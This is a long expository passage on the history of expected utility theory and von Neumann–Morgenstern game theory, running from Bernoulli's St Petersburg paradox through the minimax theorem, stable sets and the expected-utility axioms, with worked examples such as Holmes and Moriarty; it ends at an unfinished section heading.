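# Von Neumann–Morgenstern game theory and expected utility as a theory of rational choice

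## Strategy and risk before 1944

Expected utility theory is a mathematical account of choices whose results depend partly on chance, while game theory covers choices whose results depend partly on what other people choose. John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician, and Oskar Morgenstern, an Austrian economist, joined the two in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). In 1950 the American mathematician John Nash extended game theory to any number of players with any mix of interests. Economists have since based their standard model of a rational agent on this work, and auction designers, biologists and people who debate the future of artificial intelligence have borrowed from it.

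The problems of strategy and risk are much older than the book. Insurers priced risk well before anyone had a theory of it, and people playing cards for money have long tried to work out what their opponents are thinking.

### The St Petersburg gamble

Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one ducat if heads comes on the first throw, two if it comes on the second, four if it comes on the third, doubling with each further throw. What is Paul's side of the game worth?

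Mathematicians of the early eighteenth century valued a gamble by its expected value, the sum of each prize multiplied by its probability. In the St. Petersburg game, Paul has one chance in two of winning one ducat, one in four of winning two, one in eight of winning four, and so on without end. Each product is half a ducat, so the expected value is infinite, and by this rule Paul should refuse to sell his chance at any price. Yet he will most likely win only a ducat or two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, the Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the problem in a letter of 1713, with a die instead of a coin. He thought any reasonable man would gladly sell his chance for twenty ducats.

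Paul faces a lottery, which in this subject means any list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A sea voyage or a harvest is also a lottery.

Nicolaus's cousin Daniel published an answer in 1738, in a Latin paper that economists mostly know from its English version, Bernoulli's *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954). He argued that a ducat has the same price for everybody, but its utility, the good it does its owner, depends on the owner's circumstances. If a very poor man had a ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, he would be wise to sell it for 9,000, and a rich man would be wise to buy it from him. Bernoulli therefore averaged the utility of the money instead of the money itself, and the result is what economists now call expected utility.

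To calculate anything, Daniel Bernoulli needed a curve relating wealth to utility. He supposed that a small gain *dx* adds utility *dy* in inverse proportion to current wealth *x*, so that *dy = b dx/x*, where *b* is a constant. Adding up the small gains from a starting fortune *a* gives *y = b* log(*x/a*), a curve that always rises but gets steadily flatter.

Suppose two players with 100 ducats each stake 50 on a fair coin. Each will finish with either 50 or 150, which is 100 on average, so by the old rule the game costs them nothing. But the average of the logarithms of 50 and 150 is the logarithm of √(50 × 150), or about 86.6. Playing is therefore worth the same to each of them as owning 86.6 ducats for certain, so each loses the equivalent of more than 13 ducats by accepting a fair bet. A player who began with 200 ducats and made the same bet would lose only about six. The same method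 gives the St Petersburg gamble a finite value. Paul's position is worth exactly two ducats to a man who owns nothing, about three to a man with ten ducats, about four to a man with a hundred and about six to a man with a thousand.

Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, had reached the same idea in a letter of 1728, using different curves. If no sum above about 17 million ducats is any better than 17 million, the gamble is worth 13 ducats. If utility grows as the square root of money, it is worth 2.9. A logarithm, a square root and a ceiling all produce sensible prices, so the gamble alone gives no reason to choose among them. Bernoulli supported the logarithm with little more than a comparison of two fortunes, and he admitted exceptions, such as a rich prisoner who needs exactly 2,000 more ducats to buy his freedom. The logarithm also fails to resolve every version of the paradox.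 As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, citing the mathematician Karl Menger's 1934 work, someone can raise the prizes so that their utility, rather than their amount in money, doubles with every throw. The expected utility is then infinite. Cramer's ceiling prevents this, because no such prizes exist under it.

### Rankings in place of numbers

In the 1870s, economists such as William Stanley Jevons and Léon Walras reasoned about utility as if it were a quantity, like heat. By the 1930s, many economists had concluded that there was no way to find the right utility curve. In *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value*, Hicks and Allen (1934) argued that an economist can construct a scale of preferences from what people buy, but cannot derive any particular utility function from that scale.

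If someone chooses tea over coffee and coffee over water, the utilities 3, 2 and 1 fit these choices, and so do 100, 2 and 1, or any other numbers in the same order. The sizes of the numbers, and of the gaps between them, therefore correspond to nothing the person does. Only the agent's ranking of options remains, which is called a preference relation and written as "X is at least as good as Y".

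This mattered beyond questions of method because economists had based definitions on differences in utility. The standard definition of how two goods are related, which Hicks and Allen traced to Francis Edgeworth and Vilfredo Pareto, assumed a utility function. On that definition, bread and butter are complements if having more butter increases the extra utility of another loaf. Suppose a shopper's choices fit the utility function *xy*, for *x* loaves and *y* pats of butter. More butter then increases the extra utility of another loaf, so the goods are complements. But log(*xy*) ranks every basket in the same order, and with that function butter makes no difference to the extra utility of another loaf. The function −1/(*xy*) also gives the same order, but with it more butter reduces that extra utility. The definition therefore gives three contradictory answers for the same shopper making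 the same purchases. Pareto himself had only partly moved to rankings, and *A Note on Pareto's "Sunto"* (2005) mentions a debate over whether he was an inconsistent believer in rankings, a believer in measurable utility, or merely confused.

In the 1930s economists kept the ranking of a consumer's preferences but discarded the sizes of the gaps between utilities. This did little harm to the study of ordinary shopping but a great deal to the study of risk, because Bernoulli's averaging depends on those gaps. Suppose a person who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water must choose between coffee for certain and a coin toss between tea and water. If the utilities of tea, coffee and water are 3, 2 and 1, the coin toss averages 2 and ties with coffee. If they are 100, 2 and 1, it averages 50.5 and is much better than coffee. The ranking of the drinks is the same in both cases, so it cannot settle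 this choice. Lengwiler (2008), in *The Origins of Expected Utility Theory*, judges that the earliest statements of the theory were the most powerful and that weaker ones followed. Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from a ranking of gambles as well as certain outcomes, and showed from a few axioms that such a ranking yields numerical utilities that can be averaged.

### Holmes, Moriarty and the chessboard

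Morgenstern came to the problem of strategy through economic forecasting. In a 1928 book and again in a 1935 essay, he used an episode from Arthur Conan Doyle to criticize economists' habit of assuming that everyone foresees the future perfectly. Sherlock Holmes is on the train from London to Dover, fleeing Professor Moriarty, who means to kill him. Holmes sees Moriarty at the station and expects him to hire a faster train and wait at Dover, so he gets off at the one stop on the way. This works in the story, but a cleverer Moriarty would have foreseen it and gone to the intermediate stop. A cleverer Holmes would have foreseen that and stayed on to Dover, where a still cleverer Moriarty would be waiting, and the reasoning can continue without end. Because Moriarty needs to be where Holmes is and Holmes needs to be elsewhere, they cannot both predict each other correctly and act on the prediction.

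In Morgenstern's chase, Holmes and Moriarty are the players. A strategy is a complete plan for what a player does in every situation that can arise. Here it is only a choice of station, but in chess it would cover every position on the board. A payoff is a number that measures what a player gets from the outcome. A game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss, which is approximately true of the chase.

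Chess is also zero-sum, but it has no endless regress. The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo showed why in 1913, in a short paper that Schwalbe and Walker (1997) translate in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*. He asked whether mathematicians could define the value of a chess position without referring to a "perfect player". His answer was that a position is winning for White if there is a set of continuations that all end in a White win within a fixed number of moves, and that includes a way for White to go on whatever Black plays at any point. If no such set exists but there is a similar set in which White never loses, White can hold a draw. If there is neither, Black can force a win.

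So every position has one of three values, which do not depend on the players' psychology. Zermelo left open which value the starting position has, and remarked that chess would no longer be a game if the exact answer were known. Later writers have credited him with a proof that works backwards from the end of the game, but Schwalbe and Walker show that he never used this method. He was more interested in how long a forced win can take. He argued that it need take no more moves than there are possible positions, since a longer win would have to repeat a position, and White could have made the later winning move the first time. In 1927 the Hungarian mathematician Dénes König noticed a gap in this argument, because Black might not play the same way both times. Another Hungarian, László Kalmár, closed the gap soon afterwards.

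White's guarantee holds against every reply because both players see the whole board. Holmes has no such guarantee, because whichever station he chooses, Moriarty has a choice that kills him.

In 1921 the French mathematician Émile Borel let players choose at random. According to *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001), he considered symmetric two-person games in which each player has a finite list of "methods of play", and assumed that for any pair of methods one can calculate who is likelier to win. He then asked whether a player could use each method with a set probability so as to win half the time whatever the opponent did.

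With three methods of play, a player can choose among them at random in proportions that give the opponent no advantage. In an invented example, method 1 beats method 2 with probability 0.8, method 2 beats method 3 with probability 0.7, and method 3 beats method 1 with probability 0.6. A player who always uses the same method will probably lose to an opponent who can predict it. Suppose instead that the player uses method 1 one time in three, method 2 one time in six and method 3 half the time. The chance of winning against method 1 is then 1/3 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.2 + 1/2 × 0.6, which is exactly one half, and it is the same against methods 2 and 3. An opponent who knows these proportions still gains nothing. The same principle explains bluffing in poker, a game Borel also wrote about. A player who bets high only on good hands reveals them, so the player must sometimes bet high on bad hands, and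 do so unpredictably.

Borel doubted that a player could always find a mixture of methods that is safe even when the opponent knows it. In 1921 he expected this to fail with more than three methods. By 1923 he had shown that it works with five, and he thought it probably would with seven but not with larger numbers. By 1926 he considered the question open. The historian Luca Dell'Aglio traces the doubt to Borel's interest in psychology, since Borel wrote more than once that the better judge of character has an advantage. Kjeldsen is unconvinced, and the calculations support her, because a safe mixture leaves a good psychologist nothing to exploit. She attributes Borel's difficulty to his working on one player's problem at a time instead of studying both players' choices together.

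Holmes should therefore choose his station at random, but the right odds depend on how much better one outcome is than another. Even odds would be wrong, for example, if Moriarty would lose little by missing him at the intermediate stop and everything by missing him at Dover. A ranking of the outcomes is not enough to fix the odds, so the 1944 book assigns numbers to the outcomes and calculates the odds from them. A theory of strategy thus needed the measurable utility that economists had just given up, which is why one book had to deal with both problems.

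### Three uses of a theory of choice

In his paper, Bernoulli asks whether Caius, a merchant in St Petersburg, should insure goods in Amsterdam that will fetch 10,000 rubles if they arrive. Five ships in a hundred are usually lost on the route at that time of year, and the cheapest insurance costs 800 rubles. The expected loss is only 500 rubles, so under the old rule he should not insure. By the same rule, nearly every insurance contract is a mistake for one side. Under Bernoulli's rule, Caius should insure if his other wealth is less than about 5,043 rubles and take the risk if it is more. An insurer worth more than about 14,243 rubles should accept the same contract, so both can gain.

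Bernoulli offered his theory both as advice and as a description, claiming that its results "harmonize perfectly with experience". Elsewhere he used it as a standard of rationality, writing that anyone who bets any part of a fortune on a mathematically fair game "acts irrationally". He moved between these uses without comment, as many later writers have done.

A theory of rational choice can be read as a description of behavior, as advice, or as a definition of an ideal agent, and each reading needs a different test. If merchants with 20,000 rubles keep buying insurance at 800 rubles when Bernoulli's calculation implies they should decline it, the theory is wrong as a description of them. It may still be good advice if Bernoulli's merchant Caius, having followed the reasoning, wants to act on it and fares better when he does. A definition of an ideal agent can survive both the merchants'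 habits and Caius's refusal, but it can fail by being inconsistent, as perfect foresight does when Holmes and Moriarty both have it. A defender of the theory can fairly retreat from description to advice, or from advice to the ideal, provided they also give up the theory's predictions.

### What the mathematics had to supply

A theory of choice under risk had to begin with an agent's ranking of lotteries, which an observer could in principle record. It then had to state exactly which rankings can be represented by Bernoulli's averaging of utilities, and how much freedom remains in choosing the utility numbers. Without the second result, it would not answer the 1930s objection to measurable utility.

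A theory of strategy needed a definition of a game wide enough to cover chess, poker and the choice of station that Holmes and Moriarty each face on the Dover train. Von Neumann had one by 1928, which Kjeldsen reconstructs. A game is a finite series of events, some left to chance and some to the players. The rules fix who makes each choice, what that player knows at the time, and everyone's final gains, which must add up to zero. Because a strategy is a complete plan, any such game can be reduced to a single step in which every player picks one plan without knowing what the others have picked. Chess then has the same form as the choice of station, with a far longer list of plans.

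Because Moriarty could learn any advice given to Holmes, a solution had to remain good advice when both players knew it.

Other people also had to be able to find mistakes in a theory of strategy. König published the gap in Zermelo's argument fourteen years after it appeared, and he could point to the exact step that failed. Nobody could have done that with a maxim about judging one's opponent. Borel's doubt about larger games was equally exact, and von Neumann proved it wrong in 1928.

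## The minimax theorem and the 1944 book

Von Neumann presented his answer to Borel's question at a seminar in Göttingen in December 1926 and published it in 1928. He showed that every two-person zero-sum game in which each player has finitely many strategies has a value. One player can be sure of getting at least that much on average, and the other can be sure of paying no more than that on average.

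### Why random play ends the outguessing

Suppose each player must choose a single strategy. The maximizer, who receives the payoff, can choose the strategy whose worst result is best. That result is a floor on the payoff. The minimizer, who pays, can reason the same way in reverse to find a ceiling. The floor is never above the ceiling but is often below it, and then at least one player would gain by learning the other's choice.

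Von Neumann let both players choose at random, as Borel had, using what are now called mixed strategies. Write *p* for the maximizer's probabilities, *q* for the minimizer's, and E(*p*, *q*) for the average payoff when the two meet. The minimax theorem is then:

max over *p* of min over *q* of E(*p*, *q*) = min over *q* of max over *p* of E(*p*, *q*)

On the left, the maximizer commits to a mixture, knowing that the minimizer will see it and choose the most harmful reply. On the right, the minimizer commits first. The equation means that with mixed strategies, moving second gives no advantage, even though the second player knows the first player's mixture.

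In Kjeldsen's reconstruction of the 1928 paper, von Neumann supposed, against the rules of the game, that one player had found out the other's choice, and asked what the other should choose under that threat. If Holmes draws his station at random, Moriarty can reproduce every step of his reasoning and learn the odds, but he still won't know which station Holmes will draw, or where to get off himself.

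### The chase solved

In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern modeled Moriarty's pursuit of Holmes as a zero-sum game, with payoffs that Carter (1988) sets out as a table in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*. Moriarty gets 100 for killing Holmes and loses 50 if Holmes reaches Dover without him and escapes to the Continent. He gets 0 if Holmes escapes at Canterbury, the only stop on the way, because Holmes is then alive but still in England.

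| Moriarty's payoff | Holmes goes on to Dover | Holmes gets off at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty goes on to Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty stops at Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

Without random play, the most Moriarty can guarantee himself is 0, by going to Dover, and Holmes cannot guarantee holding him below 100, since Moriarty could catch and kill him at either station. Suppose Moriarty goes to Dover with probability *x*. If Holmes goes there too, Moriarty averages 100*x* − 50(1 − *x*) = 150*x* − 50. If Holmes gets off at Canterbury, Moriarty averages 100 − 100*x*. Raising *x* increases the first average and lowers the second, so Moriarty's worst-case average is highest when the two are equal, at *x* = 0.6, where both are 40.

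Holmes can do the same calculation. If he goes to Dover with probability *y*, Moriarty averages 100*y* by going to Dover and 100 − 150*y* by stopping at Canterbury. Both are again 40 when *y* = 0.4. Moriarty can therefore guarantee himself an average of 40, and Holmes can keep him from averaging more.

The two men meet at Dover with probability 0.6 × 0.4 and at Canterbury with probability 0.4 × 0.6, so Moriarty catches and kills Holmes 48% of the time. Holmes escapes to the Continent 16% of the time and gets away at Canterbury the other 36%. The killings add 48 to Moriarty's average payoff and the escapes to the Continent subtract 8, which gives 40.

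If Moriarty tossed a fair coin, he could be sure of only 25. If he lost 100 instead of 50 when Holmes escaped to the Continent, he would go to Dover two times in three, and Holmes would go there one time in three. Holmes would thus try for the Continent less often because escaping there had become better for him, which few people would guess without the algebra.

Kjeldsen mentions a criticism that minimax play is too defensive, and the example supports it. Holmes's 40/60 mixture protects him against an opponent who reasons perfectly, but it does not exploit an opponent's mistakes. If Moriarty always went to Dover out of habit, the mixture would still give him 40, while Holmes could hold him to 0 by always getting off at Canterbury.

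In a footnote on Conan Doyle's ending, where Holmes gets off at Canterbury, von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked that the odds were really in Moriarty's favor and that Holmes was "as good as 48% dead" when his train left London. Carter calls the 48% phrase extraordinary, because Holmes will end up either alive or dead and 48% is only the chance, beforehand, that he will die. The phrase may well be a joke. The remark about the odds is more misleading, since Holmes survives 52% of the time and Moriarty comes out ahead only on the payoffs that von Neumann and Morgenstern chose. Conan Doyle's ending is also the most likely of the four possible outcomes.

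### A short proof, and linear programming

Von Neumann's proof was long and hard. Forgó (2004), in *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory*, writes that it used a fixed-point theorem, which gives conditions under which a function maps some point to itself. Kjeldsen read the 1928 paper closely and found no mention of fixed points, although a later reader can extract a fixed-point argument from it. Von Neumann did not make that connection in print until 1937, in a paper on economic growth.

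The American mathematician Lynn Loomis published a half-page proof of the minimax theorem in 1946, which von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, thinks should be in every textbook. Suppose both players can use mixed strategies. Let *u* be the highest expected payoff the maximizer can guarantee, and *v* the lowest expected payoff to which the minimizer can hold the maximizer. Loomis proved that *u* = *v* by induction on the number of strategies, starting from the case where each player has only one and the two values are equal.

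In a larger game, the maximizer has a mixture that secures the floor *u*, and the minimizer has one that secures the ceiling *v*. If every strategy of the maximizer earns exactly *v* against the minimizer's mixture, and every strategy of the minimizer gives up exactly *u* against the maximizer's, then the average payoff when the two mixtures meet equals both *u* and *v*, and the proof is done. Otherwise some strategy does worse for its owner. Suppose it is one of the maximizer's, so that it earns less than *v* against the minimizer's mixture. Deleting it leaves a smaller game, which has a value *w* by the induction assumption. Since deleting a strategy never helps the maximizer, *w* cannot exceed *u*.

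If *w* were less than *v*, the minimizer could shift the original mixture slightly toward the one that is best in the smaller game, pushing the payoff of every remaining strategy below *v*. The deleted strategy's payoff was already below *v*, and a small enough shift would keep it there. The minimizer would then have a ceiling lower than *v*, which contradicts the choice of *v* as the lowest. So *w* equals *v*, and since *u* lies between them, *u* equals *v* too.

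The theorem guarantees that good mixtures exist, but a player also has to find them. If Moriarty chooses Dover with probability *p* and Canterbury with probability *q*, he must make a guarantee *u* as large as possible while 100*p* − 50*q* ≥ *u* and 100*q* ≥ *u*. This is a linear program, a problem of maximizing or minimizing a weighted sum within limits that are also weighted sums. Holmes also has a linear program, which minimizes a ceiling *v*. Moriarty's limits come from the columns of the payoff table and Holmes's from its rows.

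Mathematicians call two programs related in this way duals. For another example, suppose a factory manager chooses how much of each product to make from limited materials to earn the most. The dual problem is to price the materials so that their total value is as low as possible, while the materials in each product are worth at least what the product sells for. No production plan can earn more than the materials are worth at such prices. By the duality theorem, the best plan earns the same amount as the lowest total value of the materials, as long as both problems have a solution that meets their constraints. Applied to Moriarty's and Holmes's programs, the theorem gives *u* = *v*.

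In October 1947 the American mathematician George Dantzig described his first ideas about linear programming to von Neumann. According to von Stengel, von Neumann responded with an "eye-popping" lecture on duality, which he guessed was equivalent to his minimax theorem. The minimax theorem follows easily from duality. In 1951 Dantzig tried to prove the converse by turning any pair of dual programs into a zero-sum game with one extra strategy. If an optimal mixture uses that strategy with positive probability, dividing the other probabilities by that probability solves both programs. If the probability is zero, the mixture may give no information about the solutions, as Dantzig pointed out. Von Stengel shows that the assumption needed to exclude this case is strong enough to prove duality without the game. Ilan Adler fixed the proof in 2013, and von Stengel's paper contains a more direct fix.

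Linear programming made it routine to solve games too large for hand algebra. Forgó uses a penalty kick as an example, with plausible but invented scoring rates. The kicker and goalkeeper each choose right, middle or left. The kicker scores 5 times in 10 if the keeper guesses the correct side, 3 in 10 if both choose the middle, and 8 or 9 in 10 otherwise. In the linear program's solution, each player chooses right with probability 5/12, left with probability 5/12 and the middle with probability 1/6, and the kicker scores about 72% of the time.

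### Three players and a prize

More than half of the 1944 book concerns games with three or more players. In these games, two players can form a coalition against a third, so the minimax theorem does not determine the outcome by itself.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo can have a prize of 100 as soon as any two of them agree on how to split it. This is a slightly simplified version of the majority game that the book uses to introduce the subject. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that players can form coalitions, which are groups bound by an agreement to act together, and can pay each other for joining. They described a game by its characteristic function, which gives the total each coalition can guarantee itself whatever the other players do. These totals can be calculated with the minimax theorem, because a coalition facing all the remaining players is one side of a two-person game. In the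 majority game, a single player can guarantee 0, any pair 100, and all three together 100.

An imputation is a division of the whole proceeds that gives each player at least what they could get alone. One imputation dominates another if every member of some coalition gets more from it and the coalition is strong enough to secure those shares. If Ann, Ben and Cleo's shares are (60, 40, 0), in that order, Ben and Cleo can both do better with (0, 60, 40). Ann and Cleo can then both do better with (40, 0, 60), and Ann and Ben can both improve on that by returning to the original division, (60, 40, 0).

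The same is true of every division of the prize. The three pairs' totals always add up to 200, so at least one pair gets less than 100 and could take the whole prize. Economists later called the set of undominated divisions the core, and in this game it is empty.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, therefore gave up looking for one best division and defined a solution as a set of them, now known as a stable set. It has two properties:

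- No division in the set dominates another division in the set.
- For every division outside the set, some division in the set dominates it.

The three even splits, (50, 50, 0), (50, 0, 50) and (0, 50, 50), form a stable set. Moving from one to another benefits only one player, who cannot force the change alone. In any other division at least two players get less than 50, and the even split between those two dominates it.

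This set also explains why Ben should keep to an even split with Ann. Cleo can offer him a better deal of 60, but if he accepts, Ann could offer Cleo 50. Cleo would take it, and Ben would have nothing. The terms of an alliance therefore depend on the other alliances its members could form. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not try to predict which pair would agree.

### Too many solutions, then none

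The majority game has infinitely many other stable sets. Nakayama's *The Dawn of Modern Theory of Games* describes "discriminatory" ones, in which two players collude against the third. Suppose Ann and Ben always give Cleo 10 and divide the other 90 between themselves in any way. Together, these divisions form a stable set. Within it, Ann can gain only at Ben's expense, and neither can act alone. If someone proposes giving Cleo more than 10, Ann and Ben can both do better inside the set. If someone proposes giving Cleo less, she can join whichever of the other two has the smaller share, and both will gain.

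The outsider can be any of the three players, and the fixed amount can be anything below 50, not just 10. Every division of the prize gives somebody less than 50, so every division belongs to some stable set. The theory rules out some combinations, since (60, 40, 0) and (0, 60, 40) cannot belong to the same set. But it does not exclude any single result, even in the simplest game with three players.

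Von Neumann and Morgenstern expected that a game could have several stable sets, and they defended this. They read each stable set as a "standard of behavior", a social order that lasts once everyone accepts it, and thought it natural that the same physical circumstances could support more than one. This is reasonable as a remark about societies, but it leaves the question of who gets what to history or custom, which the theory does not describe.

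Some stable sets had no plausible social meaning. The economist Martin Shubik, a graduate student at Princeton from 1949, recalls in *Game Theory at Princeton, 1949-1955* that the mathematicians Lloyd Shapley and Donald Gillies were looking for a game without a solution. He says they found stable sets so strange that a person could write their own signature into one.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern required that every game have a solution, writing, "There can be, of course, no concessions as regards existence." If a game had none, they wrote, the theory would have to change fundamentally. They proved that every three-player game of the kind they studied has a solution, found solutions in all the other cases they tried, and hoped for a general proof. Shubik remembers that the betting at Princeton favored von Neumann.

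In November 1967 the American mathematician William Lucas described a game with ten players and no stable set. He published a detailed proof in *The Proof That a Game May Not Have a Solution* (1968). In 1979 Olga Bondareva and two colleagues proved that every game with four players has a stable set. When Forgó wrote in 2004, nobody knew whether this is also true of games with five to nine players, or of games of any size in which the total payoff is constant. He also reports a conjecture that games without stable sets are rare, since small changes to the numbers in the known examples produce games that have one.

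Nisan (2021) argues in *What is a VNM stable set, really?* that Lucas's result makes stable sets inadequate for determining what happens in a game, and he proposes a broader definition that always has a solution. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard, Lucas refuted the theory. But the abundance of solutions did more damage, because it left the theory without a prediction even in small games where a stable set certainly exists.

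### Why so little of economic life fitted

Von Neumann and Morgenstern called the theory of games "the proper instrument with which to develop a theory of economic behavior". Their strongest result, the minimax theorem, covers only two-person zero-sum games. People usually trade because both sides gain, so such games are not typical of economic life, as von Neumann and Morgenstern admitted.

Suppose a house is worth 200 to its owner and 300 to the only buyer. Any price between 200 and 300 leaves both better off, and changing the price helps one at the other's expense, so no division of the gain dominates another. The stable set consists of every price in the range. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged that economists already knew the price was indeterminate. They argued that a new science should first prove familiar results exactly, as physics had started with falling bodies, and they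 said they had no answer to questions such as how to stabilize employment.

For larger markets, the theory assumed binding agreements. Competing firms usually have none, and in Forgó's example of a few firms selling the same product, antitrust law forbids them. Their interests are also not exactly opposed, since they all profit from a high price. The book therefore had no suitable method for a few rivals who decide separately, the situation to which economists later applied Nash's equilibrium. The characteristic function also needs a number for every possible coalition, and ten players can form 1,023 of them.

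The theory was also static. It could show whether a social order was stable but not how one arises or gives way to another. And it assumed that players know everything about the game except what its rules hide from them, such as an opponent's cards. Von Neumann and Morgenstern defended this assumption by arguing that some things economists blamed on ignorance, including discrimination, occur in their theory even when players are fully informed.

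Economists objected most to the book's treatment of money. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that everyone wants only money and that a unit of it gives everyone the same satisfaction, so a coalition can divide its total in any way without changing it. Shubik recalled economists of the 1950s mocking this as a "utility pill" and dismissing the theory of coalitions because of it. The assumption was a convenience, and he and Shapley showed in 1953 that coalition games don't need it, but a full theory without it took much longer.

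The assumption had two parts. Calculating Holmes's odds requires utilities that can be averaged, which the book's axioms justify for one person at a time. Sharing a prize among Ann, Ben and Cleo also requires that utility can pass from one person to another without loss, which no axiom about one person's choices can establish.

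## The expected-utility theorem, 1947–1954

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's solution to the chase depended on utilities that can be averaged. The first edition of their book listed axioms about how a person ranks lotteries and stated that such utilities follow from them. They added the proof in the second edition, in 1947. The result is a representation theorem, which shows that choices obeying certain axioms can be described as maximizing some quantity, in this case expected utility.

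Economists now usually start from four axioms. *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory*, part of the HET Website's online history of economic thought, takes them from a 1967 paper by N. E. Jensen.

### Four axioms about lotteries

Let *p*, *q* and *r* be lotteries over the same list of outcomes. A sure outcome counts as a lottery with a single prize. The notation *p* ≽ *q* means that the agent finds *p* at least as good as *q*, *p* ≻ *q* means that *p* is strictly better, and *p* ∼ *q* means that the agent is indifferent. The lottery α*p* + (1 − α)*r* gives a ticket for *p* with probability α and a ticket for *r* otherwise.

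- Completeness: for every *p* and *q*, either *p* ≽ *q* or *q* ≽ *p*, or both.
- Transitivity: if *p* ≽ *q* and *q* ≽ *r*, then *p* ≽ *r*.
- Continuity: if *p* ≻ *q* ≻ *r*, there are probabilities α and β, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that α*p* + (1 − α)*r* ≻ *q* and *q* ≻ β*p* + (1 − β)*r*.
- Independence: for every *p*, *q* and *r*, and every α above 0 and up to 1, *p* ≽ *q* exactly when α*p* + (1 − α)*r* ≽ α*q* + (1 − α)*r*.

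Completeness requires that someone with job offers from a bank and from a start-up that may fold within a year either prefer one job or find the two equally good. Some philosophers reject this axiom because it rules out being unable to compare the options. Transitivity requires that a commuter who prefers the train to the bus and the bus to the car also prefer the train to the car. The usual defense of transitivity is that others could exploit a commuter with circular preferences through a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave the commuter worse off.

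The continuity axiom applies even to extreme outcomes such as death. Suppose a diner prefers a good restaurant across town to a dull one next door, and prefers either to dying in a car crash. The axiom implies that the drive is worth it if the chance of a fatal crash is small enough, and not worth it if the chance is large enough. People who drive to dinner seem to accept such small risks. Someone who refused any risk of death for a better meal, however small the risk, would violate the axiom.

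HET Website's *The Early Debates* illustrates the independence axiom with two travel agencies. One gives each customer a ticket to Paris and the other gives each a ticket to London. A customer who prefers Paris goes to the first. Both agencies then announce that one customer in five will get a book of London theater vouchers instead of the ticket. By independence, the customer should still go to the first agency. The vouchers would go well with a trip to London, but that is no reason to switch, because nobody gets both the vouchers and the ticket.

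The notation also contains the assumption that the agent does not care whether chance operates in one stage or two. Suppose lottery *p* pays 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and *q* pays 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. A coin toss between tickets for *p* and *q* is then treated as identical to a single lottery that pays 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.25, 0.15, 0.4 and 0.2. Someone who enjoys the suspense of a second draw would violate this assumption by preferring the coin toss.

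### The proof for finitely many outcomes

The proof measures how good an outcome is by the chance of the best outcome that the agent would accept in its place.

Completeness and transitivity imply that the agent can rank the outcomes from the best, *b*, to the worst, *w*. If *b* and *w* are equally good, then all lotteries are equally good, and any constant utility function represents the agent's preferences. Otherwise, let *u*(*w*) = 0 and *u*(*b*) = 1, and let G(*t*) be the gamble that yields *b* with probability *t* and *w* with probability 1 − *t*.

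Raising *t* always improves the gamble G(*t*). If *t* is above 0, G(*t*) differs from getting *w* for certain only in paying *b* instead of *w* with probability *t*, so G(*t*) ≻ *w* by independence. For any smaller probability *s*, the gamble G(*s*) is the same as a lottery that gives G(*t*) with probability *s*/*t* and *w* otherwise. Replacing that *w* with G(*t*) improves the lottery, again by independence, and turns it into G(*t*) for certain, so G(*t*) ≻ G(*s*).

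Take any outcome *x* strictly between *b* and *w*. The gamble is worse than *x* at *t* = 0 and better at *t* = 1, so there is a point *c* below which every gamble is worse than *x* and above which every gamble is better. If G(*c*) were better than *x*, then continuity, applied to G(*c*) ≻ *x* ≻ *w*, would give a mixture of G(*c*) and *w* that was also better than *x*. But that mixture has *t* below *c*, so it must be worse than *x*. If G(*c*) were worse than *x*, then continuity, applied to *b* ≻ *x* ≻ G(*c*), would give a mixture of *b* and G(*c*) that was also worse than *x*. But that mixture has *t* above *c*, so it must be better than *x*. Both cases are impossible, so by completeness *x* ∼ G(*c*). Let *u*(*x*) = *c*.

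Finally, take a lottery that pays *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ with probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ. By independence, replacing *x*₁ with the equally good gamble G(*u*(*x*₁)) makes the lottery neither better nor worse. Do the same with *x*₂ and the rest, until the only possible results are *b* and *w*. The total probability of *b* is then

*p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + … + *p*ₙ*u*(*x*ₙ),

which is the lottery's expected utility. Every lottery is thus exactly as good as a gamble between *b* and *w* whose chance of *b* equals that expected utility. Since a higher chance of *b* is always better, the agent ranks lotteries in the order of their expected utilities.

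It is easier to prove the converse, that anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies all four axioms. Independence, for example, holds because mixing *p* and *q* with the same *r* multiplies both expected utilities by α and adds the same amount to each.

### Three trips and one question

Dana, an invented customer of the travel agencies, likes Paris best, then London, then staying at home. Suppose she is indifferent between London for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of Paris and a 30% chance of staying at home. Her utilities are then 1 for Paris, 0.7 for London and 0 for home. She has to choose between two packages:

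| | Paris | London | Home | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package A | 50% | 20% | 30% | 0.64 |
| Package B | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.62 |

In package A, the 20% chance of London is as good to her as a 14% chance of Paris and a 6% chance of home, so the whole package is worth a 64% chance of Paris. Package B is worth a 62% chance, so she should take A. If she had needed an 80% chance of Paris to give up London, B would have been better, at 68% to 66%. She should take A if the chance she needs is below 75% and B if it is above.

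Dana's answer to one question about London thus settles her choice between any two lotteries over the three outcomes. The economist Jacob Marschak represented such lotteries as points in a triangle, where each corner stands for getting one outcome for sure. HET Website uses his diagram to show that independence makes the lines joining equally good lotteries straight and parallel. Dana, for example, will always exchange ten percentage points of London for seven of Paris and three of home, whether her chance of London is 90% or 10%. From 1953 on, critics of the theory described choices that violate this demanding prediction.

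### Scale and zero point

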